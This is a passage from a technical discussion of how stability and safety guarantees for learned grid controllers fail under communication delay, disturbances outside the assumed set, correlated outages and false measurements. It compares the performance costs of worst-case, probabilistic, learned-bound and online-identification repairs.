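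The grid is stable with a delay of 0.05 seconds, but with 0.1 seconds its frequency oscillates with a period of about 0.38 seconds, and the deviation nearly doubles each cycle until the inverters reach their power limits. The controller is monotone in both cases. As with the inner loops, the proof fails because the controller's response sometimes has the wrong sign for the current frequency.

Errors that are harmless on their own can combine to cause harm. If the inertia halves, the delay margin halves to 0.039 seconds, so the delay of 0.05 seconds becomes too long. Doubling the number of identical inverters has the same effect, because it doubles K. A utility that approves inverters one by one could therefore destabilize the grid even though each inverter passed its test. *Admissible Unit Range of Plug-and-Play Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Systems Under Delay* notes that studies of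 droop control typically assume a fixed number of units.

Testing only the longest expected delay may not be enough either, because a system with several crossover frequencies can lose stability as the delay increases and regain it at a longer one. One example in *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* becomes stable again at a delay of one second. A designer therefore has to check the whole range of possible delays.

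Feng and colleagues suggest that their theorem, which limits the effect of bounded disturbances, also covers latency, measurement errors and some cyberattacks, as long as the disturbances these cause are bounded. But a delay of T creates a disturbance of K(ω(t) − ω(t − T)), which grows as the oscillation grows, so it can't be assumed to be bounded. Their model also assumes that disturbances do not depend on past states and actions, but this disturbance does. Power limits would bound it, but even then the theorem would not rule out a permanent oscillation.

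One way to restore the guarantee is to include the delay or the update interval in the stability condition. *Asynchronous Periodic Distributed Event-Triggered Frequency Control of Microgrids* (2020) does this for a controller that communicates only when its error is large enough. Its proof that the frequency returns to the reference value requires the interval between checks to satisfy an inequality. Saxena and Fridman's *Event-Triggered Load Frequency Control via Switching Approach* derives conditions that depend on the communication delay for a similar controller. Neither controller is learned, but a learned monotone controller could meet a condition of this kind if its slope were capped, which would weaken its response to disturbances.

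### Disturbances outside the assumed set

Methods based on invariant sets, such as the gauge map, choose an action that is safe for every disturbance in a set D. Suppose a state x follows

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + d(t)

and has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The disturbance d is at most 0.1 in size and the action u at most 0.05. At x = −0.5, an action of 0.05 is just enough to prevent x from falling further under the worst assumed disturbance. If d is −0.2 instead, x drops to −0.6. From there, a guaranteed return in one step would need an action of 0.14, which is not available.

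A single disturbance outside D can therefore move the state to a place where the method has no certified action, even if all later disturbances are within D. The designer needs a separate rule for such states and a separate analysis of how that rule behaves.

Forecasts can shrink the set D, but they also introduce errors. *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Frequency Control* (2023) adapts conventional or neural controllers to predicted changes in net load and proves that the frequency returns to nominal. It leaves guarantees under noise and prediction errors to future work.

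Rare outages are hard to bound because they often share causes. Suppose two lines each fail on 0.1% of days. If the failures were independent, both lines would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years, and a designer might leave that case out of D. But if one severe storm a year has a 10% chance of taking out both lines, they fail together about once in ten years. Records covering only a few years may contain no example of this.

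Falsified measurements raise a similar problem, but unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, they can all push the controller in the same direction while staying within a plausible range. A margin for measurement error protects against them only if the designer can bound how many readings may be false and by how much. Controllers that use only local measurements avoid false data from other buses, but a false local reading can still cause them to take the wrong action.

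### What the repairs cost

| Repair | What it guarantees | Cost in performance | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | The property holds for every error within a bound | Slower or stronger correction at all times, and sometimes no feasible action | The bound is correct |
| Probabilistic constraint | Violations are rarer than a stated rate | A smaller margin, but some violations | The probability distribution is correct |
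| Learned error bound | Future errors rarely exceed the bound | Data collection and a margin that depends on the data | Future errors resemble past ones |
| Online identification | Violations stop eventually | Violations while learning | The true model is among the candidates and stays fixed long enough |

In the single-bus safety layer, if prediction errors can reach 0.02 p.u., a worst-case margin raises the reactive power that the inverter must absorb from 0.2 to 0.6 p.u. An inverter with a capacity of 0.5 p.u. cannot absorb that much, so the more cautious design has no guarantee at this step.

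If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005 p.u., a 99% constraint needs a margin of only 0.012 p.u., and the inverter absorbs 0.43 p.u. When violations have to be very rare, the margin needed depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the errors are normal, a margin of 3.7 standard deviations allows one violation in 10,000 steps, or about one every 35 days at five-minute steps. The same margin allows about one violation a day if the errors have the same standard deviation but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are more common.

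Learned bounds can avoid assuming a particular distribution. If a designer has recorded 999 prediction errors and the next one comes from the same process, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest recorded error. If that largest error is 0.016 p.u., the inverter has to absorb 0.52 p.u. This guarantee fails as soon as the process changes, for example after a reconfiguration or when a newly trained policy takes the grid to different operating points.

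Online identification can track such changes, but its estimates improve most from control steps that go badly. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment, the error in the estimated X fell most sharply when the voltage violations were largest. A designer could combine online identification with a worst-case margin, using a small step size at first and a larger one once the data have ruled out the high values of X.

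According to Su and colleagues, few power-system studies use probabilistic constraints to handle the gap between simulation and reality, and more use robust reinforcement learning, which aims to make the policy itself adapt better to uncertainty. Training on many different grids may well produce a policy that tolerates more model errors, but simulations are the only evidence of that tolerance unless a proof or a check covers those errors.
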